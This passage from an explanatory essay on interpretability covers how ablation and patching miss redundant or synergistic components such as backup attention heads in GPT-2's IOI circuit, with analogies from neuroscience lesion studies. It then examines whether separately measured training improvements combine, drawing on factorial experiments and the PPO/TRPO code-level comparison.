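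Denoising can miss early components, because a late component's output already reflects everything that came before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and promotes "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, since its normal output was computed when both words were in place, but denoising the head alone does not. A researcher who used only denoising would therefore find the neuron and miss the head it depends on.

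### What an automated search does with an OR gate

ACDC works by noising, and which input of an OR gate it keeps depends on the order in which it tests them. If it tests A first, the output doesn't change because B is still on, so ACDC deletes A's connection. When it then tests B, no other input keeps the gate on, so the output changes and ACDC keeps B's connection. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A's instead.

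Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer model whose two heads feed an OR gate. They also tried two other search methods, and neither found both heads. One of them, which estimates importance from the effect of very small changes, found neither head because the gate's output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y). When x and y are both 1, the term 1 − x − y is −1, so a small change to either input leaves the output at exactly 1. The team note that the toy problem has many easy fixes, but that it is less clear which ones would help in real language models.

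A circuit that contains only one input to an OR gate is faithful, because one input is enough to perform the task, but it is incomplete. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) test for completeness by removing the circuit from the model and checking whether the behaviour disappears. In this case the behaviour remains, because the input that the search discarded is still in the model and still works.

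Chen and colleagues add an ADDER gate, whose inputs each contribute independently, and derive the smallest circuit that passes each test. A faithful circuit needs every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. A complete circuit needs every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one input to each AND gate, because removing that one input turns the gate off.

Chen and colleagues search in both directions, by noising and by denoising. Noising recovers all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers all the inputs to OR and ADDER gates. A connection found only by noising therefore belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising to an OR gate, and one found by both to an ADDER gate. Two searches take far less computation than testing every combination of components, and they show how the parts work together as well as which parts are involved. In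 language models, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were both necessary.

Real components are rarely just fully on or off. Removing the three name-movers in GPT-2 small eliminates 0.28 of the margin when the backups are present, and restoring them adds 1.00 when the backups are absent. A search that keeps anything with an effect above 0.2 would find the name-movers both by removing them and by restoring them, and would classify them as inputs to an ADDER gate. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would find them only by restoring them (denoising) and would classify them as inputs to an OR gate. Chen and colleagues provide a score for checking that the two searches work at the same scale, but the classification here depends on the cut-off even though the same cut-off is used in both directions.

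One gate can also mask the effect of another. Suppose C = (A OR B) AND D. Noising A does nothing because B still satisfies the OR, and denoising A does nothing because D is still corrupted. Patching one component at a time therefore misses A in both directions. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by assuming that every gate connects directly to the output.

### Heads that matter only in combination

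A and the name-movers seem to be in much the same position. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI-circuit heads being on or mean-ablated. Their single-head score is the change in the margin when one head is restored and the other nine stay ablated. They also calculated the most each head adds in any combination.

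| Head | Restored alone | In its best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 0 (name-mover) | −0.24 | +0.78 |
| Layer 9, head 9 (name-mover) | −0.05 | +0.53 |
| Layer 4, head 11 (previous-token head) | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Layer 8, head 6 (S-inhibition head) | +0.47 | +1.82 |

Aghilar and colleagues describe the first three heads as nearly invisible to single patching. This is slightly inaccurate for the layer-10 head, since restoring it alone does noticeable harm. Still, nobody would pick any of the three as a useful part of the circuit based on the first column.

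Their low scores make sense given how the circuit works. S-inhibition heads steer the name-movers away from the repeated name, so a name-mover restored without them gets little information about which name to choose. Removing a name-mover from the full model also has little effect, because the backups compensate. In the terms of the last example, the name-movers are A, the backups are B and the S-inhibition heads are D.

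For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues also calculated the interaction in all 256 settings of the other eight. They report the largest positive value as the pair's synergy and the size of the most negative value as its redundancy. The previous-token head and the induction head have a synergy of 0.282 and no redundancy. The induction head and a head that detects duplicate words have a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Pairs of name-movers average 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, so whether two heads help or duplicate each other can depend on the setting of the other eight.

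The synergy scores are extreme values across 256 settings, only one of which is the intact model, so a pair with a high score may interact very little when the model is working normally. None of the ten heads is among the eight known backups, which kept running throughout the experiment, so even testing all 1,024 combinations of the ten could not have measured the redundancy between the backups and the name-movers.

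### Frozen networks and retrained ones

Every test so far leaves the model's weights unchanged and measures how a trained network performs after losing a part it had throughout training. If the network trains further without the part, or trains without it from the start, other parts may learn to do that part's work. This differs from self-repair, which happens within a single run and involves no learning.

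The right test depends on its purpose. To explain how a model produces its answers now, researchers should test the frozen network. An engineer who plans to delete a component and then continue training, or who wants to know whether the next model needs it, should test the retrained network. Ablations of a training recipe always involve retraining.

Removing a part can have very different effects depending on whether the network is retrained afterwards. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied VGG-19, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They removed a quarter of the filters (pattern detectors) in an important layer, retrained the network, removed another random quarter and repeated the process. A single episode of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even when up to 80 percent of a layer's filters were gone. A large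 loss of accuracy without retraining is therefore weak evidence that a retrained network would need the same filters. However, the network adapted after each round, so the study doesn't show that it could recover as well from losing 80 percent at once.

The same team found redundancy without retraining in a much smaller network that recognizes handwritten digits. Removing two units together did more harm than the two separate removals combined. Removing a single unit can therefore underestimate its importance to the current network and overestimate how much worse a retrained network would perform without it.

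Components can change roles during further training even when nobody removes anything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned two open models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and mapped the circuit for a task 20 times in each of ten passes through the data. Each time, they added up how much the effect of ablating each connection had changed since the start. The circuits changed substantially, including on a gender task where the model's accuracy was already above 85 percent. They changed even when initial accuracy was 100 percent, so learning a new task can't fully explain the change.

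This matters for methods that first locate the components behind a skill and then train only those. The team argue that these methods rely on outdated information, because the components that matter before training may not be the ones that matter afterward. Attention components changed more than MLP components, which may explain why these methods seem to work for editing facts, which researchers associate with the MLP layers.

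But some of the movement in attention may be noise. When the team mapped the same task twice from different samples of its data, the two maps agreed less on attention than on MLP components. A measure that adds up absolute changes counts such disagreement as movement. The study also doesn't test what happens when a model trains without a given component. It can therefore show that the frozen map is a poor guide to the future, but not which components a retrained model could do without.

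### Lesions in a chip, in rats and in songbirds

Neuroscientists have used removal experiments for much longer, and two of their studies separate problems that are easy to confuse in language models. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors prevented all three games from starting, while disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. Disabling some of the rest prevented only one game from starting.

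The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a particular game happens to depend on some of them. Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to label one a *Donkey Kong* transistor, as a researcher who knew only the lesion results might. The chip has none of the complications of a language model. It is deterministic, it doesn't adapt, and the simulation allowed perfectly clean removals. So even if researchers solved the problems of spoofing and self-repair, they could still identify a necessary part by ablation and learn almost nothing about what it does. Jonas and Kording suggest lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers attempt something close to this with narrow tasks such as IOI.

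*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) found that temporary and permanent removal can give opposite answers. The rats in the study had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats can still do this 5 to 10 days after researchers destroy their motor cortex. But when Otchy's team briefly silenced a much smaller part of the motor cortex with a drug, performance dropped sharply. The team later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days afterwards its skill was unaffected.

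Zebra finches showed the same contradiction, and in them the team could trace the cause. A brain area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which helps generate the bird's song. Finches with a destroyed Nif sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Finches with a silenced Nif usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the unstructured sounds of young birds. In recordings from four birds, HVC activity collapsed as soon as Nif was destroyed, then recovered along with the song over the following hours and days. HVC can produce the song without Nif, but not immediately after losing Nif's input.

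Ablating a component in a frozen network is more like silencing Nif than like destroying it and waiting, because later components suddenly receive input they did not encounter in training and cannot adjust. Performance may therefore drop because this input disturbs those components, even if they could have done without the missing information. The comparison is limited because the finches recovered without practising, whereas a network's weights change only if someone trains it further.

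Recovery after permanent damage is also ambiguous. It could mean that the lost area was never directly involved or that another area compensated, according to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, a later study of reversible manipulations. Damaging both areas can help to decide between these explanations. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that lose one of them have only temporary problems, while animals that lose both have lasting ones, as expected if the two areas formed an OR gate.

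In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the finches alongside self-repair in language models to argue that causal relevance is not the same as a causal role. If ablating a component changes a behaviour, researchers can conclude that the behaviour depends on that component under that intervention. To claim that the component performs a certain operation, they should state the operation in advance and predict which later quantities will change, when, and which will stay the same. A claim about how several components work together needs further tests whose results would differ under rival explanations.

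Hu and colleagues give an example from mice that must remember which movement to make after a delay. Neurons in both halves of the brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan for the movement and that the intact side can restore the other. Silencing only one side could not have established this.

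## Are the compensating parts dormant backups, or were they active all along?

The word "backup" suggests a spare part that sits idle until something fails. An ordinary ablation can't confirm this, because it only compares the system with and without the original part. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single clear explanation. Two papers from 2026 find more order in it, but they appear to disagree about what a compensating part is. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes compensating parts as dormant, and finds them by removing the part they stand in for. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts were pushing against that part all along, so removing it only releases the push.

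### Searching for parts that gain importance

The search in *Conditional Co-Ablation* starts from a primary set that the researcher already knows, such as the three name-movers in GPT-2 small. The researcher ablates each of the other heads twice, once with the primary set in place and once without it, and scores the head by how much its effect grows:

score = size of effect without the primary set − size of effect with it

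The method measures an effect by how far the ablation shifts the model's predictions over all possible next tokens, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A head whose effect is the same size in both states scores zero, even if that effect is large.

The change in a head's effect equals minus its interaction with the primary set, treated as one part. In the earlier example, the search tool and the encyclopedia had an interaction of −30, so search adds 30 more points once the encyclopedia is removed. With several primary heads, the change combines the candidate's interactions with each of them, with each pair of them, and so on. The team prove that no other terms contribute, because terms that don't involve the candidate are the same in both states and cancel. The search for compensating heads therefore covers every combination at once, and needs only 283 passes through the prompts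 for 141 candidate heads. It can't show which combination was responsible, and it can miss interactions of opposite sign that cancel each other.

The team also prove that testing parts one at a time in the intact model can fail completely. Their proof uses a tiny model:

output = q + (1 − q)b

Here q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is 1 when the backup works and 0 when the researcher ablates it. In the intact model, q is 1 and b drops out of the formula, so neither ablating the backup nor nudging b slightly changes the output. The same tests on a part that isn't in the formula would give the same results. Once the primary set is gone, the output equals b. Ablating the backup then reduces the output from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant part still changes nothing. This example shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

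### How well the search works

The team tested the search on the IOI task by checking how highly it ranks the eight documented backups among the 141 candidates. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 for random guessing).

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
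| Best standard attribution method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head without the name-movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |

The ranking is good but far from perfect, since only four of its top eight heads are documented backups. It also depends on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the team picked the 16 that most closely matched the name-movers in depth, in how much damage their removal causes and in how far it shifts the predictions. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

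The test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name-movers. The team therefore chose a second set of five likely backups using only the intact model, mainly based on where heads attend and what they copy. The search found these with an AUC of 0.983.

But measurements of the intact model can pick out likely backups. Without any ablation, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name-movers gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the correct name gives 0.96. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only measurements of a part by itself, because these rankings also use knowledge of the name-movers or of the task. But it does mean the proof's perfectly dormant backup is an extreme case.

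The heads that the search finds account for some of the repair. After removing the name-movers, the team froze the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not react. The margin between the names fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were frozen. The team also added the eight heads to a circuit that had no backups. This reduced the circuit's incompleteness, the gap between how much the circuit and the full model lose when the name-movers are removed, from 0.47 to 0.24. However, adding heads chosen by the ranking in the third row of the table, which is much worse at finding backups, reduced it to 0.18. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the right heads.

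Evidence from other settings is weaker. In eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, the team removed four induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the search. This did more damage in all eight models than removing the same four with ten random heads, but in three of the models, choosing the ten by ordinary single ablations did even more damage. The team also compared the scores with a direct measure of how much each head contributes to the repair, using four kinds of primary set. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

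### Turning the signal down by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues think deletion is the wrong tool for this question. A part that switches on only when another fails can give the same readings before and after a deletion as a part that always responds in proportion to the other. To tell them apart, a researcher has to turn the signal down gradually.

The team asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false. It paired each statement with another that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which the team calls the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

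Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, gives later layers no information about which of the two statements they are processing. The dose, written λ, locates any activation on this scale. It is +1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where v is the activation that the researcher imposes, m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's value minus the normal value.

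In an ordinary ablation, the experimenter doesn't choose the dose. Setting the example neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2, which reverses and doubles the signal instead of removing it. Replacing an activation with its average gives a dose near zero over a balanced set of statements, but in these experiments the dose for a single pair could be as large as 5.1. Later parts could therefore follow a simple rule and still seem to respond erratically from one prompt to the next. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent noise in self-repair arises this way.

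At each dose, they gave a later part the activation it would have on the partner statement, and measured how much of the verdict's margin this removed. That is the part's contribution, E, and it is negative if the part was working against the verdict. Their law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The first term, own, is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal about the verdict. The slope, γ, is how strongly the core's signal changes that contribution. Parts with a positive slope are relays, which pass the signal on, and parts with a negative slope are counterweights, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. Nothing in the network has to detect that a part is missing for this rise to happen. For example, one neuron in Gemma, whose output promotes the word "wrong", takes 2.1 off the margin in the intact model (true and false statements combined) but adds 1.1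 when the team reverses the core's signal.

### How far the line holds

The team chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong", and fixed the list before trying any doses. Of the 81 parts that the core can influence, 68 had a slope distinguishable from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. The team fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions at +½ and −½, where the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Normalisation, which accounts for part of the self-repair in other experiments, explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation the team checked.

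A part's slope also tends to be steeper the more closely the core's output weights align with that part's input weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This fits the idea that the coupling exists before any ablation. But the alignment correlates about as well with a part's effect in the intact model as with its slope, and it does not predict the slope's sign.

These results make a sharp switch unlikely for most of the 68 parts, though they don't establish an exact line. By the team's measure of error, a gentle curve through the same three doses predicted the half doses about six times better than a straight line did. Beyond a full reversal the response levels off, so the team claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1, the range of natural activations. Apart from one further test on IOI, they studied only one task. The ratio of 52 to 16 comes from parts chosen for their readable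 vocabulary, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

In the IOI test, the core was the two name-movers in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, and each partner prompt swapped the two names. Ten known heads come late enough to respond. Seven of them follow the law, all as counterweights. Head 7 in layer 10, the suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues described, has by far the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest is −0.13. The other suppressing head, head 10 in layer 11, had a curved response at first. It receives the core's signal mostly through head 7, and its response became nearly straight when the team controlled head 7 along with the core.

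### A counterweight that looks dormant

The two accounts sound like opposites, but they can describe the same part. Neither paper works this out, although it follows from putting their formulas together. In the tiny model from the proof, ablating the backup lowers the output from q + (1 − q) to q, a loss of 1 − q. The proof considers only q = 1 and q = 0, but q could also take values in between. If q stands for the dose, the backup's contribution is

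E = 1 − q

This is the law of Ahmad and colleagues with own = +1 and γ = −1. In the intact model the two terms cancel, so the part contributes nothing. When the signal is removed, the part contributes 1, so it fits the description of both a perfectly dormant backup and an ordinary counterweight.

One of the 52 counterweights in Mistral is very close to a dormant backup. This neuron has own = +0.095 and γ = −0.093, so its net contribution is only 0.002 in the intact model but 0.095 at a dose of zero. Anyone who tested it only in the intact model would dismiss it.

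Whether such a part was active all along depends on whether "active" refers to its net effect or to its coupling. It has no net effect until the signal weakens, but the coupling is there from the start, since turning the signal down by a tenth gives the backup an effect of 0.1. A researcher can detect the coupling without completely removing either part, but has to change both at once. The proof therefore still holds, because tests of one part at a time will miss the coupling.

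*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of cancellation in activation patching, where a part's noising effect is its denoising effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model. For the perfectly dormant backup, an interaction of −1 cancels a denoising effect of 1, leaving a noising effect of 0. The researchers report that backups in the IOI circuit have weak noising effects because negative interactions suppress those effects. When they gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads from their normal values towards those from another prompt, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance. That pattern fits an interaction that is always present better than one that switches on. However, they measured each head's interaction with everything that bypasses it, so the result doesn't isolate the link between a name-mover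 and its backup.

### A line or a threshold?

The accounts would conflict if a part neither contributed nor responded until the primary signal fell below some level. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and accept that it would refute their explanation in any case where it was found. The table compares the counterweight described above with a hypothetical switch that starts working when half the signal is gone.

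| Signal remaining | Contribution of the counterweight | Contribution of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

The growth score is the same for both because it uses only the top and bottom rows. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* also reports an experiment with the rows between them. The team scaled down the output of all three name-movers in equal steps and, at each step, measured the average loss of margin from ablating one documented backup.

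| Name-mover output remaining | Average loss from ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.047 |
| 75% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 25% | 0.090 |
| None | 0.104 |

A straight line between the first and last values, with an intercept of 0.104 and a slope of −0.057, comes within 0.001 of the other three. The average backup therefore behaves like a counterweight. In the intact model it already has nearly half of its final effect, so it isn't dormant. It supports the correct answer throughout, but less when the name-movers are strong.

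But an average over eight heads could rise almost steadily even if each head switched on at a different level. The results for individual heads are also mixed. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, four of the eight documented backups follow the law, and two have slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The other two are in the same layer as the core, so its signal can't reach them.

One of the two with no clear slope is head 6 in layer 10, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents as an example of a dormant backup. Its direct contribution to the margin triples, from 0.07 to 0.21, after the name-movers are removed. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the teams did different things to the name-movers. Ahmad and colleagues changed only what distinguishes one name from the other, whereas a full removal takes away everything the name-movers output. McDougall and colleagues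 had found that most backups respond to something other than the predicted name, so this head could respond to the removal but not to the dose. The measurements also differ, since a head's direct contribution leaves out its influence on later heads. And when the reference activations are chosen another way, all ten heads pass the test for a slope, although the lines then predict the half doses less accurately.

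To find out, researchers could weaken the name-movers in small steps and, at each step, use the same method to measure the effect of ablating each backup separately. If a backup's contribution starts to rise at the first step, that would suggest the coupling was active all along, whereas a rise only after a flat stretch would suggest a true backup. Researchers would need to continue until they had removed the name-movers completely, because even a sharply bending curve can look straight over part of its range, and natural activations cover only part of that range. Replacing one of the layer-9 name-movers with its average takes 40 percent of prompt pairs outside the doses for which Ahmad and colleagues claim their law.

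If compensating parts respond in proportion to the damage, researchers can reveal them by slightly weakening the primary part, which is less likely than removing it to put the network into a state it never normally reaches. If some parts act as switches, this gentler test will miss them. Researchers can use the growth score to find both kinds, but only if they already know which part to remove.

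## Do separately measured training improvements add up?

Developers building a new language model can choose from many published improvements. For most of these, the inventors measured the gain separately, against a baseline of their own. Testing a combination requires a new training run, which is expensive, so developers may be tempted to assume that the separate gains add up.

### Gains measured as saved computation

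Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often express an improvement in pretraining as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same loss as the old one with half the computation, the gain is 2. When improvements don't interact, their gains should multiply, so gains of 2 and 3 should together give a gain of 6.

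Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. It needed 1.87 times as much when normalisation was applied after each layer instead of before it, 1.44 times as much with an older way of encoding the positions of words, and 1.17 times as much with an older activation function.

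They then built a "Retro" transformer with four components reverted at once, and also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

| Comparison | Product of the separate gains | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer over Retro transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 |
| Modern transformer over LSTM | 21.7 | 7.9 |

The two rows are not independent evidence. Dividing the second row by the first gives a gain of about 6 in both columns for the step from LSTM to Retro transformer, so nearly all of the shortfall in the second row comes from the same four components as in the first. The 1.33 is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training curves, the gain over the Retro transformer was 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55, while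 the gain over the LSTM was 5.9. Multiplying the separate gains overstates the total with both methods, but by different amounts.

The evidence indicates that the four components are synergistic (on the logarithmic scale), not redundant. Redundancy makes leave-one-out tests understate a component's contribution, and here the tests overstated it. In an analogy that fits this reading, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a Model T engine might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Someone who swapped each modern part for its Model T counterpart, one at a time, would therefore credit too much progress to every part. If so, a researcher who started from the 2017 recipe and added one modern component at a time might find gains that were too small, but the team didn't run that experiment.

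### Gains that depend on scale

A compute-equivalent gain can also change with the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss each type could reach with computation C. They first subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid on this text:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

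The transformer's loss falls faster as C grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. The measured gain rose from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. The exponents for the modern and Retro transformers were almost the same (0.093 and 0.089), so the gain from those four components should change little with scale.

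The amount of computation therefore acts like another component that interacts with the architecture. A small experiment can make a change look less valuable than it would be in a large model. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some changes hurt at small scale but would help at large scale. A developer who screened ideas on small models would reject such changes.

This could explain the gap between two estimates that prompted the study. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could measure at small scale, combined with published estimates for other changes, came to a factor of less than 100. Extending their curves to 2023 budgets gives a total factor of about 3,360, including a factor of 352 from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. That is a long extrapolation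 from models with at most 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction can lower the total to 485 or raise it to 35,860, even if the curves still fit the small-scale experiments.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The team estimates that a series of ever larger transformers with one further improvement, called mixture of experts, becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers of the same size, the same series has a constant twofold gain, so it shows no progress from year to year.

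### Five ingredients in sixteen combinations

Gundlach and colleagues compared the separate gains with one total, which shows that the components interact but not which ones. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) looked for interactions within specific pairs. The study used a small language model with about 51 million active parameters, trained on 300 million tokens, and turned each of five changes on or off.

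| Switch | Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|---|
| E | Mixture of experts: each token passes through a few of many small sub-networks | −0.0983 |
| M | Muon, a newer rule for updating the weights | −0.0506 |
| H | Hybrid: six of the eight attention layers become Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running memory | −0.0365 |
| S | Extra normalisation | −0.0194 |
| G | A gate on the output of attention, paid for with narrower layers elsewhere | +0.0018 |

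These losses are in nats. A reduction of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1 percent more probability on average. Each switch is a whole recipe. Mixture of experts also triples the total number of parameters, so some of its gain may come from the extra capacity.

A factorial experiment runs every combination of switch settings, which here would be 32. Sengupta ran a balanced selection of 16 (a fractional factorial experiment) and repeated each with a second random seed, which changed the initial weights and the portion of the data used. The effect of a switch, called its contrast, is the average loss of the eight combinations with the switch on minus the average loss of the eight with it off. Each effect is therefore averaged over many settings of the other switches, and every run contributes to every estimate.

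Sengupta kept the 16 combinations with one, three or five switches on. If +1 stands for a switch that is on and −1 for one that is off, these are the combinations whose five values multiply to +1, a rule that statisticians write as I = GMSEH.

Running only half the combinations causes aliasing, which means that some effects cannot be separated from each other. To measure the interaction between S and E, a researcher compares the runs where both are in the same state (S × E = +1) with the runs where they differ (S × E = −1). In every chosen run, the five values multiply to +1, so S × E always equals G × M × H. For example, if G, S and E are on while M and H are off, S × E = +1 and G × M × H = (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1. The comparison therefore measures the interaction between S and E plus any three-way interaction among G, M and H, which is the amount by which the interaction of two of them changes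 when the third is turned on. Similarly, the effect of each single switch is mixed with the four-way interaction of the others. More seeds would not separate these effects, because every repeat uses the same combinations.

### How to read an interaction

Sengupta's contrast for S and E is −0.0111. If three-way interactions are negligible, adding it to the average effect of S gives the effect of S when E is on, and subtracting it gives the effect when E is off:

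with experts: −0.0194 − 0.0111 = −0.0305

without experts: −0.0194 + 0.0111 = −0.0083

Extra normalisation lowers the loss by about 0.030 nats in a model with experts but by only 0.008 in a model without them, so the two are synergistic. The difference between these changes in loss, −0.022, is the interaction under the formula for two parts. An interaction defined this way is always twice the published contrast.

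The contrast for Muon and the hybrid is +0.0122, which indicates redundancy because lower loss is better. The hybrid lowers the loss by 0.049 without Muon and by 0.024 with it, so a developer who already uses Muon gets about half the benefit. The gate's contrast with Muon is +0.0116, which is large enough to reverse the gate's effect from −0.0098 without Muon to +0.0134 with it. Its average effect of nearly zero would obscure this small benefit in some models and small harm in others. Weak components are vulnerable to this kind of reversal.

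Sengupta concludes that the large gains mostly combine and that the interactions matter mainly for modest refinements. All ten pairwise contrasts are below 0.02, the study's threshold for practical importance, but six exceed the noise margin of 0.0043. Sengupta needed the second seed to discover this. With one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, which assumes that most effects are zero. That estimate put the variation between identical runs at about 0.020, whereas the actual repeats varied by 0.0036. Under the first estimate, only experts, Muon and the hybrid had detectable effects.

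### What happens at the plain baseline?

The readings above all assume that three-way and higher interactions are negligible. Testing that assumption takes one more run beyond the sixteen. The selection leaves out the baseline with every switch off, which an add-one-in test needs, because five values of −1 multiply to −1. It also leaves out every combination with exactly one switch off, and a leave-one-out test needs one of these.

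Sengupta did run the baseline at the first seed and found that adding the gate alone lowered the loss by 0.019. The paper doesn't compare this with what the pairwise contrasts predict, but the published numbers are enough to do so. Since the other four switches are off, the prediction is the gate's average effect minus its contrasts with M, S, E and H:

0.0018 − 0.0116 + 0.0052 + 0.0068 − 0.0012 = +0.0010

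The contrasts therefore predict almost no effect, and using only those from the first seed gives nearly the same prediction, +0.0007. The measured effect was −0.019, which suggests that higher-order interactions matter.

A formula with terms for single switches and pairs has 16 coefficients, as many as there are combinations, so at each seed it reproduces all sixteen losses exactly, including the gate-only run's. The whole error is therefore in the baseline, whose real loss was about 0.020 higher than the formula predicts. From this error and the first-seed contrasts, we can work out how much each switch would have gained in an add-one-in test.

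| Switch added to the baseline | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.088 |
| Muon | 0.082 |
| Hybrid | 0.075 |
| Extra normalisation | 0.024 |
| Gate | 0.019 |
| Sum of the five | 0.288 |
| All five together | 0.219 |

Adding up the separate gains overstates the combined gain by about a third. This is compatible with Sengupta's conclusion that the gains mostly combine, but the discrepancy is larger than one would expect from the small pairwise contrasts. Gundlach and colleagues removed components and found signs of synergy, whereas these five components were added to a bare baseline and look redundant, on a different scale. In both situations, the sum of the separate gains can overstate the total.

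The main caveat is that all five separate gains are measured against a single baseline run. If that run's loss was high by chance, every gain in the table is too large. To explain the whole discrepancy, though, the loss would have to be about 0.017 too high, nearly five times the estimated variation between runs. That estimate assumes that all configurations are equally noisy, which two seeds are too few to confirm. A few more baseline runs would show whether the baseline loss was too high, and they would take little compute.

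The result for normalisation and experts may still be right. The error of 0.020 combines sixteen higher-order interactions: ten three-way, five four-way and one five-way. If they all had the same sign and similar size, each would be only about 0.001, too small to explain the contrast of −0.0111 between S and E. But one of them could also be large, and we can't tell which from the sixteen runs.

### PPO, TRPO and the details in the code

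In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a reward for doing well, and learns to repeat what earned the reward. Much of the evidence that the parts of a reinforcement learning method interact predates language-model training. PPO, a 2017 algorithm, refined an earlier one called TRPO. Both try to limit how much each update changes the model's behaviour, and many people credited PPO's better results to its new way of doing this, called clipping.

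In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noticed that the standard PPO program also contained nine smaller changes, such as rescaling the rewards, which the PPO paper barely described or left out. The usual comparison had therefore changed both the algorithm and these details. They separated the two effects by running each algorithm with and without the smaller changes, training at least 80 agents per estimate to control simulated bodies.

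| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO, plain | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code-level changes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO with code-level changes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

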